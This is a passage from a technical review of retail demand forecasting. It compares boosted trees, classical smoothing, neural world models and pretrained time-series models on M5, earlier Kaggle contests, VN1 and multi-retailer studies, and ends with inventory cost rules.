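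Errors shared by many products explain most of this pattern. Suppose 30,000 products each sell one unit a day, with independent random variation of about one unit, and every product sells 20% more on Saturdays. A forecaster who misses the Saturday effect has a mean squared error on Saturdays of 1.04 per product instead of 1.00, which raises the root mean squared error by only 2%. In the total, the random errors largely cancel out, leaving an error of about 170 units, while the missed Saturday sales add up to 6,000 units. Correcting a small error shared by all products will therefore barely improve the forecast for any one product but will greatly improve the forecast of the total.

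Which of the simplest benchmarks is more accurate also depends on the level of aggregation. Croston's method forecasts the same amount for every day, and its error at the company total was 0.900, compared with 0.560 for repeating the sales of the same weekday in the previous week. For single products in single stores, Croston's method had the lower error (0.926 against 1.176), because one product's sales last week depend mostly on chance.

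The winner's 3% gain at the product-store level falls to 2.3% when measured against the best classical method there, a plain average of bottom-up smoothing and smoothing of the company total, which scored 0.905. As in the ten-day example, a small lead in RMSSE can still reflect a noticeably better estimate of average sales. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable, but some of it is. At many levels, especially the lowest, the best methods made larger errors at weekends, so they had missed part of the weekly pattern.

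### Benchmarks with events and food-aid days

Two classical benchmarks modelled the company's total daily sales with two explanatory variables: the number of states accepting food-aid payments that day and a marker for special events. They then divided the forecast among products and stores according to sales in the last 28 days.

The extra inputs cut the error of exponential smoothing by 25.5% at the company total and by 5.7% overall. They also made ARIMA 13% more accurate overall, but they made no real difference for single products. Neither method beat bottom-up smoothing overall, with scores of 0.679 for exponential smoothing and 0.691 for ARIMA. Exponential smoothing with events did worse than bottom-up smoothing for single stores and departments, probably because dividing up the total in fixed proportions gives every product the same weekly pattern and the same response to events.

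The leading entries used prices and applied the explanatory variables to individual products, but no classical benchmark did either. The 22.4% gap therefore combines the effects of a flexible model, learning across products, and better information. For total company sales, adding two explanatory variables to exponential smoothing closed about a third of the gap between bottom-up smoothing and the winner. A separate regression for each store or department, using prices and events, would have been a fairer classical benchmark.

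The organisers' own four machine-learning benchmarks all did worse than Croston's method (0.957), which shows how much a model's design matters. A random forest scored 1.010 when fitted to each series separately and 1.065 when fitted to a sample of all the series. Neural networks fitted in the same two ways scored 0.977 and 0.961. All four followed the design of the Greek study by Spiliotis and colleagues, so they gave every day the same forecast, and their inputs did not include prices or events.

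### How few teams beat exponential smoothing

Of the 5,507 teams in M5, 415 (7.5%) had a lower error than bottom-up exponential smoothing. The improvement was above 5% for 249 of them, above 10% for 106 and above 20% for only the five prizewinners. More than half of all teams did worse than a forecast that repeats the last day's sales for four weeks.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, argues that the contest reports underrated the simple benchmark. Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, suggests treating the 7.5% as a very rough prior probability that a new project will beat exponential smoothing. He accepts that many participants may have lost interest after a first attempt. The entry figures support this, because 2,939 teams submitted only during the practice phase and never updated their forecasts with the newest sales. Even so, if all 415 successful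 teams were among the 2,568 that submitted in the final phase, only 16% of those teams beat the benchmark, which takes almost no work to produce.

Kolassa also compared the leading entries with the benchmark series by series. The winner had a lower squared error than the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, when two equally good methods would each do better on about half. On 19.3% of the series, the benchmark beat all five of the top entries. The runner-up beat the benchmark on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to Anderer submitting whole numbers. Rounding turns a forecast of 0.3 units a day into zero, which increases the squared error on most slow sellers. The entry still came second because slow sellers carry little weight in the score.

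The order also changes when entries are ranked by their average position on each series, without weights. When Makridakis and colleagues did this, the winner came 13th among the top 50, the runner-up came 47th, and nine of the 50 ranked below bottom-up smoothing. Contestants had trained their models for the competition's score, which rewards accuracy on expensive and fast-selling products. A retailer that needs to keep thousands of slow sellers in stock would have had to train the same models for a different target.

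A parallel M5 contest required ranges of likely sales instead of single forecasts. Kolassa tested an even simpler method there, using the distribution of a product's whole sales history as the forecast for every future day. It was competitive with the top 50 entries at the product-store level but did badly at higher levels of aggregation. Similarly, for the Royal Air Force's spare parts, past demand was almost as good a forecast as any model.

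### Whether Walmart is typical

Kolassa suspects that exponential smoothing did so well because Walmart promotes little, so its sales have few sudden jumps that past sales alone cannot predict. Most retailers rely on promotions, and he expects methods that use promotion data to beat smoothing more clearly for them. If he is right, M5 understates the benefit of machine learning for a typical supermarket. But using promotion data is difficult in practice, he adds, because marketers keep inventing new kinds of promotion, such as a discount on three units of one product tied to a purchase of another and a prize draw. Someone has to translate each one into inputs a model can use.

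Theodorou and colleagues, by contrast, found only small discrepancies between the statistical features of the M5 series and those of Corporación Favorita and the Greek supermarket chain, and they take this as support for the representativeness of the M5 data. However, the Walmart series are sparser than those of the other two chains, as the table in the first section shows. Similar features also do not guarantee that methods will rank in the same order, because the features describe past sales and not how strongly customers respond to a discount. M5 is a reasonable guide to the general character of store-level sales, but a poor one to how much promotion data can improve forecasts.

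*The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) rates the diversity and representativeness of M5 as moderate. It reports that the series range from 96 to 1,941 days in length, with a median of 1,782. Half of them therefore cover almost five years or more, so M5 provides little evidence about forecasting for new products or for companies that keep short records.

Another doubt is whether the leading entries did well partly by chance in the test period. Most of them trained models on many series together, forecast each product in each store and added up the results. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2022) call this the global bottom-up approach and check how robust its success was. Kolassa credits them with first analysing a problem he calls overfitting to the leaderboard. For a contestant, finishing 20th is hardly better than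 finishing 50th, so an unusual forecast that might reach the top ten is more attractive than a safe one. Some unusual forecasts will do well by chance, and those end up at the top of the final ranking.

The design of the score makes this more likely. Most of the gain came from 154 overlapping series over a single 28-day period, and the company total is just 28 numbers. A team that correctly guessed the general trend of Walmart's sales in those four weeks gained at all nine upper levels at once. Anderer's scaling of his forecasts to the trend worked this way, and it might have lost him his place in a different month. The gains at the product levels are small, but they are averages over thousands of products, so a guess about the general trend matters much less there.

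Kolassa does not think chance explains the whole result. He says overfitting alone cannot explain why boosted trees have done well in contest after contest.

### Why trees did so well

Four of the five M5 prizewinners used LightGBM, although researchers at the time favoured neural networks. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to explain this in *Forecasting with trees*. Most of them worked at Amazon, and they had expected neural networks to work best on this kind of data.

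Their main explanation is that contestants could use the tree software as a black box. None of the top teams reported changing LightGBM's code. Teams spent their time on inputs, settings, validation and averaging, which are easy to discuss and share on a public forum. The default settings are also good. One team entered LightGBM with very little work on its inputs and finished 59th of 5,507, more than 10% ahead of exponential smoothing.

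LightGBM also has features that suit retail sales. Its trees split each input at a threshold, so the input's scale doesn't matter. Neural networks are sensitive to scale, and a pooled network has to handle products that sell one unit a week alongside others that sell hundreds a day. LightGBM also handles missing values and product codes on its own. It had the Tweedie loss built in, while Jeon and Seong had to program it themselves because the neural forecasting packages lacked it.

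An experiment on the product-store series shows how much expertise the networks needed. Januschowski and colleagues ran DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a range of likely sales, and measured its error across the range. The error was 0.440 with default settings and fell to 0.347 when they replaced the default sales distribution with one designed for counts. The winner of the parallel contest on ranges had an error of 0.336. That one setting accounted for nearly all of the gap, and a contestant with limited time might not have found it.

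Tree-based methods therefore succeeded in M5 because their software was mature as well as because they were accurate. At Amazon, neural networks eventually replaced a tree-based method for the hardest retail forecasts, but only after intense research. A retailer with a small team is in much the same position as a contestant, so it also benefits from a method that is easy to use.

### Six earlier contests on Kaggle

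*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviews six contests that Kaggle ran before M5, between 2014 and 2018, four of them on retail sales. All six had daily or weekly data and either explanatory variables or information on how the series were grouped.

| Contest | What teams forecast | Series | Horizon | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 2014 | Weekly sales value of each department in each store | 3,331 | 1–39 weeks | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simple averages, after a pooled step that filtered out noise |
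| Walmart storms, 2015 | Daily unit sales of products in stores around extreme weather | 255 | 1–7 days | A smoothed baseline plus a pooled linear regression |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily sales value of each drugstore | 1,115 | 1–48 days | Averaged XGBoost models |
| Wikipedia, 2017 | Daily views of each page | about 145,000 | 12–42 days | Averaged recurrent neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita, 2018 | Daily unit sales of each product in each store | about 210,000 | 1–16 days | LightGBM and neural networks, averaged |
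| Recruit, 2018 | Daily visits to each restaurant | 821 | 1–39 days | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks, averaged |

Classical and statistical methods won the first two contests, and machine learning won the other four. Bojer and Meldgaard see two reasons. The first is that XGBoost did not exist during the first contest and was so new in the second that nobody had adapted it to sales series. The second is that the data differed. Department sales in the first contest are steady and seasonal, which suits exponential smoothing, and the extra variables, such as fuel prices and unemployment, were of little use. The storm contest had few series and allowed teams to use sales from after each storm. The later contests had many irregular series, along with promotions, holidays or reservations that teams knew in advance. Weather added little even in the storm contest, where teams had the actual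 weather rather than a forecast.

Bojer and Meldgaard compared each contest's winner with the better of two simple benchmarks: repeating the last value and repeating the last season. The benchmark's error was 36% to 42% higher than the winner's in four of the contests and more than double the winner's in the Rossmann and Favorita contests. These are weak benchmarks, however. Bojer and Meldgaard avoided exponential smoothing because they would have had to fill in missing values first, so the percentages are not comparable with the 22.4% in M5.

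Stronger classical methods came much closer to the winners. In the first Walmart contest, a weighted average of the two nearest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and holidays, was 4% worse than the winner. In the Wikipedia contest, a mixture of Kalman filters (a classical smoothing technique) and medians of past values finished eighth, about 6% behind the winner. A Kalman filter was 2.4% behind in the restaurant contest. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA with an XGBoost correction trailed the Rossmann winner by 11%.

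The Favorita contest is the closest to the problem of restocking a shop, and no simple method appears among its reported leaders. The winner trained a separate model for each of the 16 days ahead and got the best results using only the last one to five months of sales. But the contest scored forecasts by the squared errors of logarithms, which favours low forecasts for slow sellers. In the ten-day record with average sales of 0.5 a day, the best constant forecast under this measure is about 0.28. A shop that ordered by such forecasts would run short, so a high rank in this contest is not direct evidence that a method is useful for stock control.

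Bojer and Meldgaard could not test whether the differences between entries were due to chance, because Kaggle did not release the test data. Many contestants kept their methods private. To check their conclusions, Bojer and Meldgaard wrote down nine predictions for M5 before it ended. They correctly predicted that pooled models would beat models fitted to single series, that boosted trees and neural networks would beat the classical benchmarks, and that averages of several models would take the top places. They also expected contestants to invent new ways of combining forecasts across levels, but the winners mostly added up their product forecasts or scaled them.

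### VN1 and the no-change forecast

VN1 took place in September and October 2024 with more than 250 participants or teams. They forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 products of online sellers. As in M5, the final round provided no feedback, and each team could submit only one set of forecasts. The organiser, the forecasting consultant Nicolas Vandeput, describes the results in the journal Foresight (2025). He measured the entries by

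$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum |f-d|}{\sum d} + \frac{\left|\sum (f-d)\right|}{\sum d}$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $d$ the actual sales. The first term is the absolute error relative to sales, and the second is the overall bias. The bias term reduces the advantage that absolute error gives to a forecast of zero. In the ten-day record, a forecast of zero scores 200% and a forecast of 0.5 scores 160%. But the second term adds up errors over all products, so forecasts that are too low for some products can offset forecasts that are too high for others.

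| Entry or benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| 1st: LightGBM, seasonal ARIMA and a seasonal index, averaged | 46.4% |
| 2nd: two LightGBM versions and the classical Theta method | 46.6% |
| 4th: Temporal Fusion Transformer (neural network) | 47.7% |
| 5th: LightGBM and TimesFM, a pretrained model | 48.1% |
| No-change forecast (repeat the last week's sales) | 50.7% |
| 20th: LightGBM and two classical methods | 52.7% |
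| Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

Fourteen of the top 20 entries used LightGBM, and most entrants combined several forecasts. Yet only eleven entries, about 4% of the field, ranked ahead of the no-change forecast, and the winner's score was 8% lower than that forecast's. One participant tried several models, concluded that the no-change forecast was best, submitted it and finished 12th.

Vandeput attributes this to timing. The sales history ended on 1 January and the test ran from 8 January to 1 April. The 12-week average included the busy weeks before Christmas, so its forecasts were far too high, while the no-change forecast used only the last week, when sales had already fallen. He thinks a test a few weeks later would probably have reversed the order, and he advises against using no-change as a benchmark because it is usually too easy to beat. Here, though, the moving average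 was the misleading benchmark, since it made almost every entry look good. A seasonal exponential smoothing model would have been more informative, but Vandeput reports no result for one.

The files also lacked stock levels, so entrants had to guess which zeros in the sales data meant a product was unavailable. Vandeput's consultancy uses LightGBM, and a contest with one test period is not enough evidence for his recommendation to make it the backbone of a forecasting system.

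### The best of thousands of attempts

A contest's winner is picked from many entries after the scores are known, so its lead may be partly luck. Suppose that 100 teams have equally good methods and that chance moves each team's monthly score by about 2%. The best score will then be about 5% better than the average. Im's 3% lead over third place in M5 could easily be due to chance. The 106 teams that beat exponential smoothing by more than 10% are harder to explain by chance, though all of them were scored on the same four weeks.

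A company also has to choose its method before it knows the result, and contestants often chose badly. In M5, 415 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, but 672 would have done so if each team's best submission had counted. The other 257 teams had made a forecast that beat the benchmark but chose a different one as their final entry.

A company that starts now has an advantage over the contestants because it can copy methods that worked. The M5 prizewinners had to explain their methods, and the organisers publish much of the code. The 59th-placed entry suggests that a standard LightGBM model with sensible inputs would get most of the available gain. But the typical entrant did not beat exponential smoothing, and even successful entrants usually beat it by less than 10% on a score that mostly reflects store and company totals. In forecasting one product in one store, the best M5 entries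 beat the benchmark by about 4%.

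## Tests across several retailers, including pretrained models

M5 and most earlier contests each ranked methods on one company's sales. A ranking that holds at Walmart may not hold at a grocer that changes its prices every week. To find out, researchers have to run the same methods, tuned the same way, on several retailers' data. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) did so in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, using nine public data sets from four retailers.

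Six of the nine datasets are product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, with weekly sales from 1989 to 1997: cheese, snack crackers, soft drinks, bottled juice, painkillers and frozen entrees. The others are the Walmart data from M5, data from ten Corporación Favorita stores, and weekly sales of 55 breakfast products in 77 stores. Every model forecast sales of each product in each store, eight weeks ahead on the weekly data and 28 days ahead on the daily data. Iyer and Dabbeeru then added up the forecasts and scored them with the M5 measure, averaged over all levels of detail.

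### Boosted trees against a "world model"

The main comparison is between LightGBM and a neural network that Iyer and Dabbeeru call a world model. The term comes from AI research on planning, where it means a network that predicts how a situation will change under a planned action. Here the planned actions are prices and promotions. The network condenses the recent sales and prices of one product in one store into a list of numbers, called the state. A second part takes this state and next week's price and promotion and computes next week's state, then repeats the step for each further week. The sales forecast for a week is

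$$\hat y = \ell \cdot e^{\,b} \cdot e^{\,g(\text{plan}) - g(\text{no plan})}$$

where $\ell$ is the product's recent average sales, $b$ adjusts this average for the week in question, and $g$ is the network's estimate of the effect of the plan. With no promotion and a regular price, the last factor is exactly 1. If a product sells 20 a week, $b$ is 0 and the difference in $g$ is 1.1, the forecast is about 60.

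Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned both models on early test periods by changing one setting at a time. They kept a change only if it lowered the error by more than the random variation between training runs, which left 23 changes from 1,029 runs. They then scored the final settings on later periods not used for tuning. This mattered because gains during tuning poorly predicted gains in the next period, with a correlation of 0.29 for the world model and 0.05 for LightGBM.

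Neither the world model nor LightGBM was better overall. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared them at each level and in each period, and counted a difference as clear only if it persisted when they resampled the products. The world model was clearly more accurate in 57 of 240 comparisons and LightGBM in 63. A simple average of the two forecasts did better than either, with the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases (nine data sets, each scored for whole stores and larger units, for products, and for the whole forecast period as one total). At the product levels, the average was 3% more accurate than LightGBM on the Walmart data and 6% on the Favorita data.

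On a final period of sales held back from eight of the data sets, the average of the two models' forecasts was the most accurate on only three data sets. Iyer and Dabbeeru recommend the average as the safe choice because it was never less accurate than both models. This is true of any average of two forecasts, because its root mean squared error cannot exceed the average of their two errors. The evidence for combining the models is therefore the 22 cases in which the average beat both.

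### Which products suit which model

The table gives the number of data sets on which one model was clearly more accurate than the other for each kind of product. Fast sellers are the products that together make up 80% of unit sales. Products with a short history had their first sale less than 26 weeks before the forecast.

| Kind of product | LightGBM clearly better | World model clearly better |
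|---|---|---|
| Price cuts in at least a quarter of periods | 6 | 2 |
| Fast sellers | 6 | 3 |
| Long history | 6 | 3 |
| Slow sellers | 4 | 5 |
| No price cuts in the past year | 3 | 5 |
| Short history | 1 | 6 |

The first three rows support LightGBM less strongly than they seem to. In each row, LightGBM's six wins were in five Dominick's categories and the breakfast data, while the world model was better at both Walmart and Favorita, so each model won at two retailers. Iyer and Dabbeeru had also picked four of the Dominick's categories because an early version of the world model did badly there. The short-history result is more consistent, as the world model was ahead at Walmart, at Favorita and in four Dominick's categories. For new Walmart products, its error was 15% lower than LightGBM's (0.866 against 1.024), though these were under 2% of the Walmart series.

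The loss functions used in training may explain part of LightGBM's lead on fast sellers. LightGBM's loss measures errors in units sold, so fast sellers influence it more. The world model's loss measures errors relative to each product's usual sales, so every product counts about equally. A retailer could change either loss function without switching models.

Both models relied on prices and promotions, but much less at Walmart than elsewhere. Iyer and Dabbeeru gave the trained models a plan with regular prices and no promotions or events. LightGBM's error for single products in single stores rose by 0.006, or under 1%, on the Walmart data. It rose by 11% for painkillers, 34% for soft drinks and 41% on the breakfast data. Removing an input from a trained model exaggerates its value, because a model trained without it would have learned to rely on other inputs. The contrast between retailers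 still supports Kolassa's suspicion that M5 understates how much promotion data can improve forecasts.

The study offers little evidence about classical methods. The only simple time-series method in its main comparison repeats the sales of one season earlier, and the comparison omits Croston's method and SBA. In a side test, Iyer and Dabbeeru used exponential smoothing to forecast products, stores and totals separately, then adjusted the forecasts so that they added up. The best version used no price or promotion data but still beat the average of the two learned models on soft drinks (0.617 against 0.650) and snack crackers (0.698 against 0.790). Its advantage came from stores and totals, and the side test has no separate score for single products in single stores.

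### Products missing from the training data

Retail chains add products between training runs, and the model must forecast their sales too. Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated this on five data sets by leaving a fifth of the products out of training. They then gave each model the recent sales of those products and had it forecast future sales. LightGBM normally takes the product's code as an input, so they also fitted a version without it.

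| Data set | World model, error | LightGBM with code, error | LightGBM without code, error | LightGBM with code, forecast as share of sales | LightGBM without code, forecast as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 93% | 105% |
| Snack crackers | 0.626 | 0.753 | 0.663 | 68% | 85% |
| Breakfast products | 0.546 | 0.843 | 0.603 | 66% | 90% |
| Walmart (M5) | 0.862 | 0.918 | 0.851 | 84% | 97% |
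| Favorita | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.797 | 77% | 95% |

With the product code, LightGBM forecast far too little for products missing from the training data, as low as two thirds of actual sales. Its error was up to 0.311 higher than when the same products were in the training data, because the trees learn how much a product usually sells from its code and have no such information for a new one. Without the code, LightGBM's error rose by at most 0.061, and the world model's rose by at most 0.040. The world model was clearly more accurate than LightGBM without the code on four of the five data sets and matched it on the Walmart data.

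These losses can mislead, because removing the code also made LightGBM less accurate on products in its training data. On cheese, the loss fell from 0.058 to 0.002, but the error on the missing products did not improve. The loss shrank because the code-free model was less accurate on the same products when they were in the training data (an error of 0.730, against 0.673 with the code). On the other four data sets, removing the code reduced the error on the missing products. A chain that uses LightGBM could run both versions and switch each new product to the version with the code after the next training run. Both versions used rolling averages of past sales, but these did not fully replace the code for products in the training data.

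All the missing products had recent sales for the models to use, so the test applies to the weeks between a product's arrival and the next training run, not to a launch with no sales. A chain that retrains every week would have few products that arrived since its last training run.

Pooling data across retailers did little to improve forecasts for products a chain already sells, although theory allows for gains from pooling within one retailer. When Iyer and Dabbeeru trained each model on several data sets together, the error fell by at most 0.003 and in one case rose by 0.215.

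### How pretrained models forecast without fitting

Pretrained forecasting models take pooling much further. Their developers train a large neural network once, on many unrelated series, and release it. A retailer can then give the network a product's past sales and get a forecast without further training. The network can do this because it was trained on the same task. It received the first part of each series and predicted the rest, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to reduce the error.

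Pretrained models differ in how they turn numbers into inputs, as Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. Amazon's first Chronos model sorts each value into one of a fixed set of intervals and treats the intervals like words, so it forecasts much as a language model predicts the next word of a text. Google's TimesFM, with 200 million weights, cuts the series into blocks of consecutive values and predicts the next block. Laglil and colleagues also found that further training on a user's own data consistently improved accuracy, but this extra step makes the models less convenient to use.

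Most of these models forecast from one series alone, without prices or promotions. The model in *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) also accepts inputs whose future values are known, and supplying them raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. With TimesFM 2.5, a linear model first estimates the effect of these inputs, and the pretrained network then forecasts what remains. Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, takes future prices and promotions directly.

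Pretrained models do very well on general benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares results on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks, and each of the three pretrained models it lists had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural alternative. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) reports that the best pretrained models forecast Poland's electricity load 12 hours ahead with an error of about 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. The ARIMA model had a fixed form that captured only short-term dependence, so it was a weak benchmark for a series with a strong daily cycle. The pretrained models were no better than a forecast of almost no change at predicting the next day's price of a stock-index fund, because daily price changes are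 almost unpredictable.

Store-level sales look more like the second case. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) found that at least 40% of values are zero in 24% of the forecast periods in GIFT-Eval and 1.6% of those in BOOM, another large benchmark. A high rank on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts slow-selling products well.

### Pretrained models on retail sales

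The table gives the errors Iyer and Dabbeeru reported, averaged over all levels from single products to the chain total. The smoothing column shows results from the side test described above, using the best of several adjustment methods for each data set.

| Data set | LightGBM | TimesFM with plan | TimesFM | Chronos-Bolt | Timestral, past sales only | Exponential smoothing | Seasonal repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
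| Walmart (M5) | 0.697 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 | 0.988 | 0.945 | 1.146 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast products | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 1.038 |
| Painkillers | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 1.341 | 0.836 | 1.374 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.673 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 1.012 | 0.878 | 1.279 |
| Cheese | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.742 | 1.187 |
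| Frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.476 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.677 |
| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.858 | 0.617 | 1.001 |
| Snack crackers | 0.778 | 0.855 | 1.079 | 2.316 | 3.277 | 0.698 | 1.399 |

LightGBM was more accurate than every pretrained model on eight of the nine data sets. The exception was the breakfast data, where TimesFM with the plan beat it. Without the plan, TimesFM was about as good as exponential smoothing. Its error was lower on six data sets, by 10% at most, and higher on three, by more than 30% for soft drinks and snack crackers. Knowing the promotions helped TimesFM a great deal where promotions matter, cutting its error by 30% on the breakfast data, but it made the Walmart forecasts slightly worse.

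Timestral did worst when it received the plan. Its error for painkillers was 13.9 because the researchers averaged its range of forecasts into a single number, and a few extremely high values dominated the average. They had chosen this rule before the test. The error reflects the averaging more than the network, but any retailer who needs one number per product also has to choose how to convert the forecasts.

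TimesFM was more useful when combined with other models. Adding its forecast, with the plan, to the average of LightGBM and the world model lowered the error for single products in single stores on six of the nine data sets, by up to 2.5%.

### Sparse sales and the median

Pretrained models lose their advantage on sparse series. *Foundation or Formula?* simulated intermittent demand and found that TimesFM-3 had an RMSSE of 0.694 to 0.760, depending on series length, compared with 0.694 to 0.763 for SBA and 0.692 to 0.744 for the plain average of past sales. The simulated sales were independent from one period to the next, so the past average was close to the best possible forecast. The test does show that TimesFM-3 estimates an average about as well as methods designed for the purpose.

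Schoess and von Wangenheim tested whether pretrained models can detect patterns in real sales. They took 5,979 series from the M5 data and 26,427 from Favorita, and had 12 models forecast the next 64 days. They ranked those days by the forecast and checked whether the days with sales ranked highest. A score of 0 means a random order and 1 means a perfect one. For comparison, they used simple summaries of each product's history, such as how often it sold on each weekday.

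On the Walmart data, the reference scored 0.043, the median pretrained model scored 0.005 below it, and the best scored 0.013 above it. On the Favorita data, the reference scored 0.103 and the best model scored 0.023 higher. The days on which a single product sells are hard to predict with any method, and a weekday count captures most of the pattern these models detected.

The networks evidently contain more information than their forecasts show. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a small linear classifier on the internal values of six of the models, using the retailers' own records of when sales occurred. The best classifier beat the reference by 0.033 on the Walmart data and by 0.092 on Favorita. Training such a classifier requires data and some engineering, which pretrained models are supposed to make unnecessary.

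Seven of the 12 models report the median of their forecast range, which is zero for any day when the chance of a sale is below 50%. Their forecast is therefore the same for a day with a 1% chance of a sale as for one with a 49% chance. On four of the five data sets, these models forecast almost no sales for all 64 days in 11% to 54% of the test periods, though every period included at least one sale. For this reason, Iyer and Dabbeeru used the mean of TimesFM's range after its median fell well below Walmart's total sales.

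### Test data that leak into training

A pretrained model may have learned from the sales it later forecasts, because its developers gather training series from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leaks, where the training data contain the test series itself, from indirect leaks, where they contain a closely related series, such as a second sensor's record of the same weather. Sales of other Walmart products over the same weeks would be an indirect leak for M5, because all the products share the same holidays and swings in store traffic.

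M5, Dominick's and Favorita are public and date from 2017 or earlier, so every pretrained model in these tests could have been trained on them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three data sets already used to train TimesFM and two other models. It reports that this overlap reduced squared error by 47% to 184%, but squared error cannot fall by more than 100%, so only the direction of the effect is usable.

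A leak would make the pretrained models look more accurate than they are. It therefore can't explain their losses to LightGBM on eight of nine data sets, but it could have helped them nearly tie with exponential smoothing. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing each model only on data from after its training cutoff. This rules out direct leaks, but newer data also differ from older data in other ways, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in error. In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish the sources of their training data alongside their scores. A retailer can avoid the problem more simply by testing models on its own unpublished sales records, which cannot have been in anyone's training data.

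### Simpler trees

LightGBM trains in minutes, but its accuracy in the nine-data-set study came after 4,305 hours of computing to tune the two models. The M5 winner's method also needed a lot of computing. Wellens, Udenio and Boute, in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, count 660,000 decision trees in its 220 models. Extending it to Walmart's 10,500 stores would take 231,000 models, even with only the 3,049 products of the M5 sample. The researchers cut training time by about 25%, with similar accuracy, by training a few models fully and using them as the starting point for the rest.

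Wellens, Boute and Udenio report in *Simplifying tree-based methods for retail sales forecasting with explanatory variables* (2024) that a simple implementation of tree-based methods can beat traditional forecasting methods, sometimes substantially, with little computing. This agrees with the result of the M5 entry that finished 59th after very little work on its inputs.

### Products on which forecasts fail badly

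An average error can hide a small group of products with very poor forecasts. In *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing*, Forouhesh (2026) compared eleven methods over 28 days on four samples of 2,000 Walmart product-store series. His method splits sales into a smooth baseline and the brief effects of promotions and events, and forecasts the two separately. The table gives the median product's absolute error relative to sales, and the share of products whose error exceeded 200%.

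| Method | Median error | Products with error above 200% |
|---|---|---|
| Forouhesh's method | 101% | 0.8% |
| ARIMA with events | 111% | 9.9% |
| SBA | 112% | 10.1% |
| Exponential smoothing with events | 111% | 10.3% |
| Croston's method | 113% | 10.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 112% | 11.1% |
| LightGBM | 112% | 11.5% |
| XGBoost, untuned | 123% | 20.0% |

The well-prepared methods had nearly the same median error and failed on about one product in ten. Boosted trees were no more reliable than SBA or smoothing. However, Forouhesh fitted the trees to each series separately, so the comparison excludes the pooled training that made them successful in M5. Tuning, which nearly halved XGBoost's failures, mattered more than the type of method.

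The low failure rate of Forouhesh's own method is less impressive than it looks, because only forecasts that are much too high can count as failures. An error above 200% is possible only when the forecast total exceeds actual sales. Suppose a product normally sells one unit every other day but sells only four in the 28 test days, one at a time. A forecast of 0.5 a day is off by 0.5 every day, or 14 units in all, which is 350% of sales. A forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100% on this and every other product.

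A method would score a median error of 101% if it forecast close to zero for most slow sellers. RMSSE penalises such forecasts, and on that measure Forouhesh's method was the worst of the eight in a smaller test, at 0.86 against 0.74 to 0.76 for the others. It also called for much less safety stock than tuned XGBoost, and stock ran out more often when promotions raised demand.

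## Stock simulations: whether a more accurate forecast lowers inventory cost

A retailer forecasts sales to decide how much to order, so a better forecast saves money only if it leads to a better order. Researchers estimate the saving with simulations that replay past sales, place the orders each forecasting method would have led to, and add up the cost of leftover stock and missed sales. In Kourentzes's simulation of spare parts, his neural networks led to fewer stockouts than Croston's method, although their forecasts were less accurate. For shop products, simulations give conflicting results on whether more accurate forecasts lower cost, largely because they turn forecasts into orders in different ways.

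### From forecast to order

Stock has to last until the next delivery. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, for example, a follow-up to VN1, entrants placed orders instead of submitting forecasts. Szabłowski (2026) describes the rules and his winning entry in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*. Entrants ordered at the end of each week, and the goods took two weeks to arrive. The stock on the shelf and earlier orders still on their way had to cover those two weeks, and the new order was for the week after. Each missed sale cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2.

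These two costs determine how much stock to aim for. An extra unit saves 1.0 if demand exceeds the existing stock and costs 0.2 if it doesn't. Adding a unit therefore pays as long as the chance that the existing stock is enough stays below

$$q^{*} = \frac{c_s}{c_s+c_h} = \frac{1.0}{1.0+0.2} \approx 0.833$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of a missed sale and $c_h$ the cost of holding a unit. The store should stock enough to meet demand in about 83% of weeks, a level known as the 83rd percentile, or quantile, of demand. This is a single-period approximation. It treats each week separately, although unsold units carry over and each order affects later ones.

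The table applies the rule to a product whose customers arrive at random and buy one unit a week on average.

| Units in stock | Chance of meeting all demand | Expected holding cost | Expected cost of missed sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

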